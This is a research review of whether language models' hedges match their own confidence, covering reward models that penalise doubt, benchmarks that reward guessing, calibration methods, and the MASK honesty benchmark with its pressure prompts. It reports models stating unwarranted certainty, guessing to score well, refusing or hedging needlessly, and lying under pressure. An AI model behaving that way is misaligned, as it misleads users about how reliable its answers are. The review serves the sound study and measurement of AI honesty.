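Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why a single measure of consistency can mislead. It had the smallest prediction errors of all 13 models, 0.08 within tasks and 0.12 across them. But the average confidence behind its markers varied by only about 8% of the mean, and its rank correlation between tasks was the lowest, at 0.32. Its prediction errors were small largely because its markers all reflected roughly the same confidence.

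The specialised prompt seems to make this worse. Liu and Cohan tried a similar prompt on four models, and in all four the average confidence behind different markers became more alike. The spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 18% to 11% for Qwen3-8B. In the table above, these are the two open models whose faithfulness scores rose with the prompt. Some of that rise may therefore come from hedging more overall, which can improve the score without telling the reader which answers are doubtful.

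Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B also show signs of needless hedging. The gap between how sure a marker sounds to people and how confident the model is tended to be larger for markers the model used at high confidence. If a marker's average confidence is 0.9, its wording can overstate that confidence by at most 0.1 on average, so a larger gap must come mainly from wording that is too weak.

This is compatible with overclaiming at low confidence. A model whose wording hardly changes with its confidence will sound too sure when its confidence is low and not sure enough when it is high.

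### Hedges compared with other signals

The mismatch would matter less if models had no better information to convey. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' hedges with the numerical confidence they stated and with agreement among repeated answers. It used factual calibration and discrimination to measure how well each signal fits the facts.

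The researchers trained a small model on people's ratings of hedged sentences to turn hedges into numbers. On test sentences, its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the prompt from Yona and colleagues' 2024 study. The test probably understates the small model's error, because the researchers kept only ratings close to the average for each intended level of confidence, which removed much of the disagreement between readers.

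The table shows SimpleQA results from September 2025. The first number in each cell is discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number in brackets is the calibration error, where lower is better.

| Model | Hedges, ordinary prompt | Hedges, prompt asking for them | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 (0.47) | 0.53 (0.47) | 0.72 (0.43) |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 (0.61) | 0.80 (0.33) | 0.84 (0.36) |
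| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.82 (0.20) | 0.49 (0.49) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 (0.70) | 0.71 (0.43) | 0.64 (0.72) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 (0.58) | 0.57 (0.43) | 0.56 (0.68) |

GPT-5's hedges barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even when the prompt asked for hedges. Its numerical confidence ratings did much better, so it had information about which answers were doubtful that its ordinary wording left out. Claude Sonnet 4's numerical ratings were no better than chance, but when the prompt asked for hedges, its hedges were the best in the table on both measures.

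Part of Claude's result may come from declining to answer. Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence when they measured discrimination, so a model could score well by refusing the questions it would have got wrong, even if the hedges on its other answers were not very informative. They left refusals out of the calibration error, which also improved greatly for Claude, so refusals can't explain the whole gain.

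Agreement among repeated answers was the best signal on average. For GPT-5 mini on PopQA, it had a discrimination of 0.81 and a calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.67 and 0.23 for hedges requested in the prompt. Asking the same question repeatedly can often provide the information needed for better hedges.

Tao and colleagues also found that GPT-5's hedges improved when it reasoned for about 1,000 tokens before answering. They compared the wording of the final answer with the facts, whereas Gani and colleagues, who found poor results for reasoning models, compared the wording of the reasoning with the model's confidence. Reasoning could improve the first match without improving the second, so the two findings may not conflict.

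### Hesitancy as a manner of writing

Models may hedge most where hedging does least to limit their claims. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 75 argumentative essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It separates genuine markers of uncertainty, which tie a claim to evidence or limit it, from "performed hesitancy", which sounds doubtful but does neither. "The data suggest that sales may fall" counts as genuine, while a remark that the issue is deeply complex counts as performed.

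The models' essays had about 11 performed markers per 100 sentences, compared with 6 in both the experts' and the non-experts' essays. Their rate of genuine markers, 24 per 100 sentences, fell between the experts' 28 and the non-experts' 18. The models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 3% for the experts and 8% for the non-experts.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The models, unlike the human writers, were told to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced the performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have caused some of it. A language model did the labelling, without a formal check against human coders. Bakhshi found no significant differences between the four models, but with only 12 essays from Gemini and 13 from Claude, the study could easily have missed some.

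The study also didn't measure the models' confidence, so it can't show that any particular hedge was unfaithful. It suggests how a model could be both overconfident and full of hedges. In an essay on the bridge, a model with 0.6 confidence that the bridge opened in 1931 might state the date flatly, then add that the bridge's legacy "remains a complex question". The essay would look cautious if we counted its hedges, but none of them would warn the reader that the date is uncertain.

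### Confident source text

One explanation for unhedged answers is that models learn from text whose writers seldom express doubt. An encyclopedia gives the opening date of a bridge without "I think", and a model trained to predict such text will learn to do the same. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite authoritative internet text as the reason models rarely express doubt before developers train them to be assistants.

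This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on text with many hedges and one on text with few. Gani and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with hesitant text and at a later stage of training. They compared ordinary versions of two small models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which is full of doubts and corrections.

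On science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.80 in the ordinary version and 0.46 in the fine-tuned version, while its confidence was slightly higher in the fine-tuned version on both measures. The decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.96 to 0.58 with fine-tuning, while its confidence rose slightly on one measure and fell from 0.91 to 0.82 on the other. This is good causal evidence that a model can learn to sound unsure from its training text without becoming correspondingly less confident. A model can probably learn to sound sure in the same way.

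Source text can't be the whole explanation. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that models with only this first stage of training used more hedges than strengtheners when the prompt asked for signs of certainty. The fully trained assistants did the reverse, so later training must have changed the balance.

### Raters and reward models that penalise doubt

The most obvious possible cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, people choose the better of two replies, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people dislike hedges, the assistant will learn to avoid them.

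Among three related GPT-3 models, the original and a version fine-tuned on instructions both favoured hedges, and only the version trained with human feedback favoured strengtheners. This is consistent with human feedback causing the shift but doesn't establish it, because the comparison covers only a few commercial models and their developer may have changed other things between versions.

A test of an open reward model gives stronger evidence. The researchers used it to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying the epistemic markers in the replies. Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with strengtheners such as "I'm certain" averaged 0.82, and hedged replies averaged −1.86. Because the researchers controlled the wording, this is causal evidence of how wording affects that reward model's scores. The higher score for plain statements fits the flat answers that most assistants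 give. But the GPT and Llama models in the study weren't trained with this reward model, so the link to their behaviour is an inference.

The pattern is much weaker in the human choices behind such reward models. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the replies that people rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. This is only a correlation, and people may have rejected hedged replies for being wrong rather than for hedging. In the same paper's tests of models, hedged answers were right less often than other answers with markers.

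Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, removed this ambiguity by keeping the answer the same. They made two copies of each reply, added a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other, and had reward models rate both. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy the better rating, even when people had rejected the original reply as the worse of a pair.

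They then tested whether this preference affects the assistant by training two versions of Llama 3 8B on the same prompts. One version used an ordinary reward model, and the other used one they had corrected to favour high confidence only on the better replies. On a set of common-sense questions, the calibration error of the assistant's stated confidence was 0.22 with the ordinary reward model and 0.12 with the corrected one, while accuracy was 77% with both. This is the clearest causal evidence for any of the proposed causes, because the reward model was the main difference between the two versions.

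Leng and colleagues studied numerical confidence scores rather than hedging words. A reward model that favours "Confidence: 9" doesn't necessarily penalise "probably", though the results for capital cities suggest that at least one does both. Ordinary reinforcement learning also didn't always make calibration worse. When the training prompts didn't ask for confidence scores, Llama's calibration error on the common-sense questions fell from 0.21 to 0.17 after training, while its accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. An assistant can become better calibrated just by getting more answers right, even if its stated confidence stays too high.

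### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that benchmarks encourage models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 0.6 confident that the answer is 1931 can expect 0.6 points for answering and none for declining. Even at a confidence of 0.05, it can expect a higher score from guessing. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the model could still expect to gain by answering at 0.6 (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2) but would expect to lose by answering at 0.3 (0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4).

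This argument explains why a model answers when it should decline. It does less to explain why the answer is unhedged, because such a benchmark gives "Probably 1931" and "1931" the same mark. Training for benchmark scores therefore gives a developer no reason to encourage or discourage hedges. If source text and human raters already favour unhedged answers, training for those scores would not correct this.

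This evidence about real models consists of an argument from incentives and a correlation that supports it. Yona and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that, on one benchmark of short factual questions, most leading models decline very few questions and make many errors. The models that decline more questions make fewer errors but also give fewer right answers.

Developers may also prefer guessing for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model was wrong 25% of the time and could tell its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as real models can. Cutting its error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions meant losing 52% of its right answers. A company might refuse to make that change for its users' sake even if benchmarks didn't exist. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train similar models under different scoring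 rules and compare how often they guess.

### Training that narrows the range of answers

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant can make its answers less varied. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that this training also degrades the model's signals of uncertainty, which are well calibrated beforehand, because it pushes the model towards its most likely answer. Most of this evidence compares models before and after the training, so it shows that the training has an effect but not which part of it is responsible.

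This change affects the two kinds of calibration differently. If training raised the share of replies giving 1931 from 12 out of 20 to 19 out of 20, answering "1931" without a hedge would overstate the model's confidence by only 0.05 instead of 0.4, so the answer would be more faithful. But the date would be as wrong as before, and asking the question again would rarely produce a different one.

Narrower answers therefore shrink the gap between a model's wording and its measured confidence, so they can't explain why the wording is stronger. They do help explain why models sound surer than their accuracy justifies. A developer who tracked only a faithful calibration score might mistake this kind of training for an improvement, even though it makes the model more likely to repeat that the bridge opened in 1931 without making that date more likely to be correct.

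## Can models be made to hedge faithfully?

Models can learn to hedge much more faithfully than they do by default. Prompts help a little and fine-tuning helps more. The best method published by June 2026 uses reinforcement learning to bring two small models to about 0.83 on cMFG*, the version of the faithfulness score that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. It is less clear whether the trained models hedge based on their own confidence or have just learned which questions usually need a hedge.

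### Early methods

The first methods aimed at factual calibration. In 2022, Mielke and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate from a chatbot's internal activity how likely its answer was to be right, then had the chatbot regenerate the answer with a matching level of confidence. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic problems labelled with confidence levels. Each label was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem, so two problems of the same type got the same label even if GPT-3 was much more likely to solve one of them.

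Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, had a simulated reader use a model's passage to assign probabilities to the answers to a related question. The model received a higher reward when those probabilities fit the truth. Suppose the passage says that a bridge "probably" opened in 1931, and the reader gives that year a probability of 0.7. If the bridge actually opened in 1934, "possibly" would have received a higher reward, even if the model's own confidence in 1931 was 0.7.

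### How far do prompts go?

Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of 16 models with the models' own confidence. The models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without any instruction about uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. The wording of the instruction hardly mattered. Twelve more elaborate strategies, including worked examples, personas and promised rewards, added at most 0.08 to a model's average.

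In the researchers' own method, MetaFaith, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet is given a "master prompt" and writes instructions that become the system prompt of the model answering the questions. The most successful instructions describe that model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. To find out which part mattered, the researchers removed the description and kept the hedges. The table shows cMFG on PopQA.

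| Model | Simple instruction | Hedge examples only | Hedge examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The description, which Liu and colleagues call crucial, helps every model, but between half and four-fifths of the prompt's gain remains without it. Much of the prompt's effect probably comes from giving the model a wider range of hedges to use.

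None of these scores is above 0.75, which a model could reach by putting "maybe" in front of everything. The prompt may mostly make models hedge more, as Liu and Cohan's results for a similar prompt suggest. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's replies to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time, but this isn't evidence that the hedges are in the right places.

### Steering the wording from inside

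A developer with access to a model's internals can change its wording directly. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a pattern of internal activity that controls how unsure a model sounds. They worked with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

1. The model answers factual questions, and a larger model rates how uncertain each answer sounds.
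2. The researchers take the questions with the most and the least uncertain-sounding answers. For each group, they average the model's internal activity at the last token of the question.
3. They subtract one average from the other. The difference, rescaled to length 1, is a direction *r* in the space of possible internal states.
4. While the model writes, they add a multiple of that direction to its internal state *h* at chosen layers, replacing *h* with *h* + α*r*.

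A positive α made answers sound less sure, and a negative α made them sound surer. The direction found on one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets. These results are good causal evidence that the direction affects wording, but they don't show that the model's wording normally depends on its confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlation between how unsure the answers sounded and how much the sampled answers varied was only 0.34.

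Ji and colleagues then used the direction to match the wording to semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers vary in meaning. The results below are averages over three datasets.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Mistral 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | 32.4% → 22.3% | 46.9% → 29.1% |
| All wrong answers | 32.4% → 25.7% | 46.9% → 35.4% |
| Right answers | 48.5% → 46.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
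| Refusals | 19.1% → 27.9% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Correlation of wording with semantic entropy | 0.34 → 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.60 |

For both models, about two-thirds of the fall in confident errors came from wrong answers that the model no longer gave, mostly because it declined to answer. The other third came from wrong answers that it still gave but now hedged. The share of right answers fell by only about two percentage points, so the change may be worthwhile. But a user who could have used "possibly 1931" as a lead often gets "I don't know" instead.

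Semantic entropy is also an imperfect target, because it rises when the replies that disagree with 1931 are spread over more years, even if the model's support for 1931 stays at 0.6. Steering by entropy would then make the model hedge "1931" more for no good reason.

### Fine-tuning on hedges that fit

Eikema and colleagues put the hedges into the training data. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), needs only a set of questions, the model itself and some helper models. Suppose the model answers the bridge question ten times. Six answers give 1931, and the other four each give a different year. FUT treats every answer in the same way:

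1. Take one sampled answer and split it into separate claims.
2. For each claim, estimate the model's confidence as the share of the *other* samples that don't contradict it. For an answer of 1931, that is 5 out of 9, or 0.56.
3. Look up a hedge for that number on a fixed scale drawn from research on how people read such phrases. A confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 gets "likely".
4. Have a helper model work the hedge into the sentence ("It is likely that the bridge opened in 1931"), or just append "It is likely."
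5. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers.

Because the method relabels every sample, not just the most common answer, the training data contain 1931 and the other sampled answers in their original proportions. In principle, the model learns to hedge without changing its answers.

The researchers trained three open models on 5,654 PopQA questions. With hedges worked into the sentence, the models scored 0.71, 0.79 and 0.78 on cMFG. Before training, they scored at most 0.59 when prompted to express uncertainty. The larger OLMo model kept most of its gain on two other sets of trivia questions (0.76 and 0.77), and its accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 points. A score above 0.75 is better evidence that models can be made to hedge faithfully than any of the prompting results.

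FUT can also produce very odd answers. In the bridge example, no other sample agrees with the single answer "1934", so its estimated confidence is 0, and the scale assigns "impossible" to anything up to 0.1. The model would then learn to reply "It is impossible that the bridge opened in 1934". This reply would score as perfectly faithful, but it would tell someone who asked for the date only that one date is impossible, and here that date is correct. It would also overstate the model's doubt, since the model gives 1934 in a tenth of its replies. Similarly, when a fine-tuned model was asked who directed *Two of Us*, it answered that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley, even when it always chose the most probable next token.

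FUT also did less well when other researchers tried it on different models. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that it brought Llama 3.1 8B to 0.66 and Qwen3-8B to 0.67 on cMFG*, and that Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%.

### Rewriting finished answers

Another option is to leave the model alone and edit what it writes. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a pipeline that does this. It first estimates how confident a reply sounds, using several language models as readers, and represents their ratings as a curve with mean μ. It then corrects the mean with a formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong:

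μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b)

logit(μ) is the natural logarithm of μ/(1 − μ), σ is its inverse, and w and b are the two fitted numbers. If w were 0.5 and b were −0.5, a reply that sounded 95% sure would get a target of 0.73. The pipeline searches a list of hedges for those whose curves come closest to the target, and an editing model rewrites the reply to include them.

Across three benchmarks and five model families, the method improved factual calibration by up to 58% and the paper's own faithfulness measure, which compares wording with the facts, by up to 66%. The method has limits for matching hedges to a model's confidence. If a model states everything flatly, every reply sounds about 95% sure, and the formula gives every reply the same target of 0.73. "Probably" would then appear in every reply and wouldn't help users decide which answers to check. The pipeline can avoid this by starting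 from token probabilities or agreement among samples instead of the reply's wording.

The other limit is that the pipeline matches hedges to how often answers are right, which can differ from the model's confidence. If a model gives 1931 in all 20 replies, but such unanimous answers are right only 70% of the time, the pipeline will add "probably". That helps the user, but it doesn't reflect the model's confidence, which was close to 1.

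### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

The strongest results come from a 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, which uses reinforcement learning. Its "metacognitive feedback" depends on how well the model judges its own performance. The method first trains the model to state numbers that faithfully reflect its confidence, then turns those numbers into words.

**The reward.** After a short round of fine-tuning that teaches the format, the model writes 32 replies to each training question and puts a number from 0 to 1 after every sentence. The researchers estimate the intrinsic confidence of each sentence from agreement among sampled replies. The main reward for a sentence is

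1 − (stated confidence − intrinsic confidence)²

averaged over the reply and given a weight of 12. Two rewards with a weight of 1 favour right answers and numbers that fit the facts, and two more, each with a weight of 3, keep the output in the required format.

Suppose the model's intrinsic confidence in the answer 1931 is 0.6. A reply that states a confidence of 0.65 gets a faithfulness reward of 12 × (1 − 0.05²) = 11.97, and one that states 0.95 gets 10.53. Training uses only the difference between each reply's reward and the group's average. If these were the only two replies, the first would be 0.72 above average and the second 0.72 below.

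**Scaling by self-judgement.** The model next sees its own reply and rates, from 0 to 1, how sure it is that the stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The researchers compare this rating with the actual share of sentences whose stated number came within 0.10 of the intrinsic one:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a reply's faithfulness is above average, training multiplies its faithfulness advantage by 1 + Z. Other replies keep their original advantage. The reply that stated 0.65 was within 0.10, so its actual share is 1. If the model predicted 0.9, Z is 0.99 and the advantage grows from 0.72 to 1.43. If it predicted 0.2, Z is 0.36 and the advantage grows to 0.98. Among replies that report confidence well, training thus favours those that the model also judged accurately. Adding 1 ensures that a faithful reply with a poor self-judgement never ranks below an unfaithful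 one on this part of the reward.

The researchers also used the model's self-ratings to choose training questions. From the PopQA training set, they took the 1,000 questions where the model rated the match between its wording and its confidence highest and the 1,000 where it rated the match lowest.

A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites each reply to express the stated number in words. It receives a description of the audience and style, and up to 20 hedges whose average rating by people in earlier surveys fell within the same 0.05-wide band as the number. A score of 0.6 might become "slightly better than even" in a research summary and something more casual in a chat. Developers can change the style without repeating the training.

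The table gives averages over ten datasets. The scores in the reinforcement learning rows are for the stated numbers, except in the last row, where they are for the rewritten text.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG* | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: cMFG* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
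| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With metacognitive feedback, in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The hedged wording conveys confidence almost as well as the numbers do. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both added the hedges and rated how decisive the rewritten text sounded, but this probably didn't matter much, because using GPT-5 mini or Qwen3-8B as the rewriter instead gave scores between 0.79 and 0.84.

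### How much of the gain is due to the feedback?

Comparing Llama's starting score of 0.60 with 0.84 may mix two measures. All ten dataset scores behind the 0.60 are identical to those in the 2025 MetaFaith paper, which used the older cMFG measure and the best simple prompt for each dataset. On cMFG, the later paper reports a rise from 0.52 to 0.82 for numbers and 0.84 for words, so the improvement is large either way.

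The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning depends heavily on one model, Qwen3-8B. Ordinary training left it slightly worse than before, at 0.51, and the feedback raised it to 0.83. The feedback added 0.07 for each of the other three models, including two smaller versions of Qwen3. Qwen3-8B also improved from 0.51 to 0.62 without the scaling when the researchers averaged its self-ratings over 20 replies before choosing the training questions. The feedback seems to improve faithfulness modestly and prevent an occasional failure.

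Training with the feedback also had varied effects on accuracy. Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%, but ordinary reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the same gain, so it presumably came from the reward for right answers. For the two smaller Qwen models, ordinary training cut accuracy from 57% to 41% and from 49% to 37%, while training with the feedback left it almost unchanged, at 56% and 50%.

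Self-judgement may not be the cause of even these gains. When Z is close to 1, the scaling doubles the advantage of the more faithful replies. A run that always doubled it, whatever the model had predicted, would show how much the predictions contribute. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Tightening the 0.10 tolerance to 0.05 lowered Llama's score from 0.84 to 0.74, and replacing the added 1 with 2 lowered it to 0.76. The researchers compared these variants on the same ten datasets they used for the main results, so the best score is probably slightly too high.

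The claim that the training generalises also needs qualifying. The reinforcement learning used only PopQA, but the fine-tuning before it used 200 questions from each of the ten tasks, labelled with the model's measured confidence. Without that fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B averaged about 0.69 instead of 0.83.

Even so, the stated numbers do vary with confidence. Liu and colleagues broke down the PopQA results by confidence level for a version of Llama trained without the scaling. It scored 0.71 where its confidence was below 0.1 and 0.90 where it was above 0.9. Those scores add up to 1.61, whereas a model that always stated the same number could reach 1.2 at most, because doing well at one end would mean doing badly at the other.

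### Saying less instead of hedging

A model can also handle uncertainty by making its claim less specific. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats a vague claim as a set of possible answers. For example, "The bridge opened in the 1930s" is true if it opened in any of those ten years.

Suppose that of the 20 replies, 12 give 1931, two give 1932, three give 1934, one gives 1936 and two give 1928. Support then depends on how much the claim covers:

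- "It opened in 1931" has the support of 12 replies, or 0.60.
- "It opened between 1931 and 1934" has the support of 17, or 0.85.
- "It opened in the 1930s" has the support of 18, or 0.90.

The system needs a rule for how much less specific to make a claim. Conformal prediction, a standard statistical technique, sets that rule using questions with known answers. A developer who wants 90% of claims to be true looks for the level of support at which the model's claims on these questions reach that rate, plus a small margin because the number of questions is limited. If that level were 0.8, the model would say "between 1931 and 1934", which is true.

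The guarantee is about factual accuracy, and it holds on average across new questions like those used to set the rule. It doesn't apply to the bridge question in particular, and a system could meet it by being right almost always on easy questions and much less often on hard ones. But the approach also tends to improve faithfulness. Answering "1931" without a hedge overstates the model's confidence by 0.4, while answering "in the 1930s" without one overstates it by only 0.1.

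With a vaguer answer, the user loses the model's best guess. Someone looking for a newspaper report of the bridge's opening would want to know to start with 1931. Some answers also have no useful vaguer version. "A British director" doesn't help someone who wants to know who made a film. For the bridge, a model can combine the two methods and say "in the 1930s, probably 1931", which states the decade flatly and hedges the year.

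### Do the labels go stale?

Teaching a model to hedge takes examples, but a fixed example is right for only one state of the model's knowledge. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox in their 2026 paper. A training label such as "likely 1931" describes the confidence of the model that produced the samples. If the developer later trains the model on engineering histories and 19 of 20 replies now give 1931, "likely" understates its confidence. Similarly, a label of "I don't know" for a fact the model knows teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have.

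FUT reduces the problem by taking its labels from the same model it trains and trying to leave the answers unchanged, but this doesn't always work. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 17 points after the training, so many of its answers must have changed, and the labels for those questions probably no longer fitted. Reinforcement learning handles this better because it measures confidence from the current model's replies. With either method, though, updating the model after training can bring the problem back.

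Repeating the work is practical for small models. Eikema and colleagues needed 15 hours to generate their data and about two and a half hours on one processor to fine-tune each model. A developer could teach hedging in the last stage of training and repeat that stage after each update. The developer would also need to refit the correction formula used to rewrite finished answers.

How much stale labels matter depends on what the model learns from them. If it memorises that the bridge question calls for "likely", the hedge becomes less accurate as the model's knowledge changes. But if it learns to say "likely" whenever its confidence is about 0.6, the old labels are no longer needed.

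### When faithfulness and accuracy pull apart

A developer usually wants hedges that fit both the model's confidence and the facts. When the model is confidently wrong, no hedge can do both. The weights in the reinforcement learning reward show how one method settles the conflict. Take a one-sentence answer with intrinsic confidence g, and suppose that answers of this kind are right with probability p. Leaving the self-judgement scaling aside, the stated number that earns the most is

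(12g + p) / 13

For the bridge, where g = 0.6 and p = 0.3, the result is 0.58. For a misconception that the model always repeats, where g = 1 and p = 0.3, it is 0.95. The factual reward lowers the result slightly, but the model still sounds nearly certain of something that is usually false. Reversing the weights would give 0.35 for the misconception, which would usefully warn the reader but poorly reflect the model's confidence.

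Liu and colleagues' 2025 experiments seem to show a stronger conflict. They combined a simple request for hedges with three methods for improving factual calibration, on four models and four datasets. Temperature scaling, which adjusts predicted probabilities with one fitted number, changed cMFG by −0.04 to +0.09. The other two methods cut it from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. One reweights the tokens used to estimate uncertainty, and the other prompts the model to gather facts and reflect before giving a confidence.

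The scores of 0.10 must partly reflect where the confidence estimates fell or how the calculation treated empty bins, because even the worst possible wording gets a cMFG of 0.25 when a model's confidence covers the whole scale. The experiment shows that a method built for factual calibration doesn't necessarily improve faithful calibration, but it is weak evidence that improving one must damage the other. Training with metacognitive feedback improved faithfulness and also reduced the gap between the models' intrinsic confidence and their accuracy.

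A reply can sometimes report the model's consistency and its accuracy separately. A user who reads "I consistently get 1931, but I'm often wrong about minor bridges" learns that asking again won't help but checking another source might. None of these methods trains models to write such replies, because they all give each claim a single number.

### Does the model consult its own confidence?

A model could score well without monitoring its own confidence. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that always hedges when a question mentions something rare. Models tend to answer questions about obscure bridges inconsistently, so these hedges would often match the model's confidence. But the model would also hedge needlessly about an obscure bridge it happened to know well.

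Good results on new datasets make this less likely but don't rule it out, because rarity is a useful clue on most factual questions. The gains from FUT carried over to other trivia questions, where the same clue would work. The position of the hedge may also matter. FUT's best version usually puts it first, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen…", so the hedge can't be based on an answer the model has already written. It could still be based on an internal state that reflects how strongly the model favours one name, or it could be a response to the question.

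The self-judgements in the reinforcement learning study don't settle the question either. Liu and colleagues report that these judgements became more accurate during training, but caution that this isn't the same as broad metacognitive awareness. Even the narrower claim is open to doubt, because once 90% of a model's one-sentence replies are faithful, it can rate every reply 1 and get an average Z of 0.9 without distinguishing the faithful replies from the unfaithful ones.

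A causal test would change the model's confidence while keeping the question and every other clue the same. Researchers could take a model that has already learned to hedge and train it further on short texts about 200 invented bridges, which it has no earlier information about. The texts would contain no hedges and would state each bridge's opening date 20 times. For a random half of the bridges, all 20 statements would give the same year. For the other half, 12 would give one year and eight would give others. The names in both halves would be equally rare and equally familiar.

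The researchers would first confirm by sampling that the model now answers consistently about the first half and inconsistently about the second, then compare its wording for each. A model that relies on rarity, or on how confidently its sources were worded, would hedge both halves equally. If the wording instead depends on the model's own confidence, the model would answer without hedging about the first half and say something like "slightly better than even" about the second.

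A second copy of the model could receive the same training with the two halves swapped. Both copies would then get the same questions, but their hedges should differ because their training differed. This also tests for stale labels, since the copies would acquire the relevant confidence only after their hedging training ended. The test comes close to the condition for an honest hedge, which is that the model would have hedged differently if its confidence had been different.

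The test has a loophole, because a model might learn that a certain bridge is "the kind with conflicting dates" and hedge for that reason, as a person might remember that historians disagree. To close it, researchers would need to change the model's internal state directly. Yona and colleagues mention concept injection, in which researchers insert a known pattern into a model's internal activity and check whether its self-reports reflect it. Here, the pattern would have to change how strongly the model favours 1931 over other years. Adding the direction that Ji and colleagues found would not be enough, because it acts on how unsure the model sounds and could change the hedge without changing the model's confidence.

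## How should an honesty test score a hedged falsehood?

Suppose a model's confidence that a bridge opened in 1931 is 0.6. It answers "Probably 1931", but the bridge opened in 1934. Benchmarks of factual knowledge mark this answer wrong, just as they would an unhedged "1931". Honesty benchmarks test whether the model believed what it said, but they also tend to treat the two answers alike, so neither kind of test gives the model credit for a hedge that matches its confidence.

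### Comparing a statement with a separate belief

*The MASK Benchmark* tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a proposition with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. In one example, reproduced in Inspect Evals' *MASK*, the model plays a communications officer who must protect a client's reputation "by any means necessary". A user then asks whether reports that the client committed fraud are true.

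For most examples, evaluators also ask the model the question neutrally, in a separate conversation. They ask it three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. Another model judges which version of the proposition each reply supports. The tested model has lied if its statement under pressure differs from the belief it expressed without pressure.

This comparison doesn't use the true answer, so a false statement that the model believes counts as honest. That is the right result for "Probably 1931". But the method treats belief as all or nothing. If a model's answers are inconsistent, MASK records that it has no belief, and none of its statements on that question can count as a lie.

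Suppose evaluators ask a model three times whether a bridge opened in 1931, and each time it has a 60% chance of saying yes. All three answers agree only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), so MASK would usually record no belief. In about 6% of runs, all three answers would be no, and a statement that the bridge opened in 1931 could then count as a lie. Requiring the answers to agree may not matter for catching blatant lies, but it excludes most of the moderately confident claims that need a hedge.

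Results also depend on how evaluators handle unclear answers. By default, Inspect Evals ignores an unclear answer to one of the related questions, but a stricter setting disqualifies the belief. Until a correction in March 2026, the software treated such answers as contradictions, so the same model may score differently before and after that date.

For numerical propositions, the software allows a 5% margin around each estimate. This is sensible for a poverty rate but not for a year, because 1931 and 1934 would count as the same answer. Evaluators would have to ask a yes-or-no question about the bridge.

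MASK's judges treat "some people say" as non-committal and "all scientific evidence indicates" as a definite claim. A hedged answer such as "probably 1931" falls somewhere between the two. If the judge reads it as a claim that the bridge opened in 1931, the hedge doesn't affect the score. If the judge instead reads it as non-committal, the answer can't count as a lie, even if the model consistently believes that the date was 1934. Under either reading, a model that leans towards 1931 can say "certainly 1931" without failing the test.

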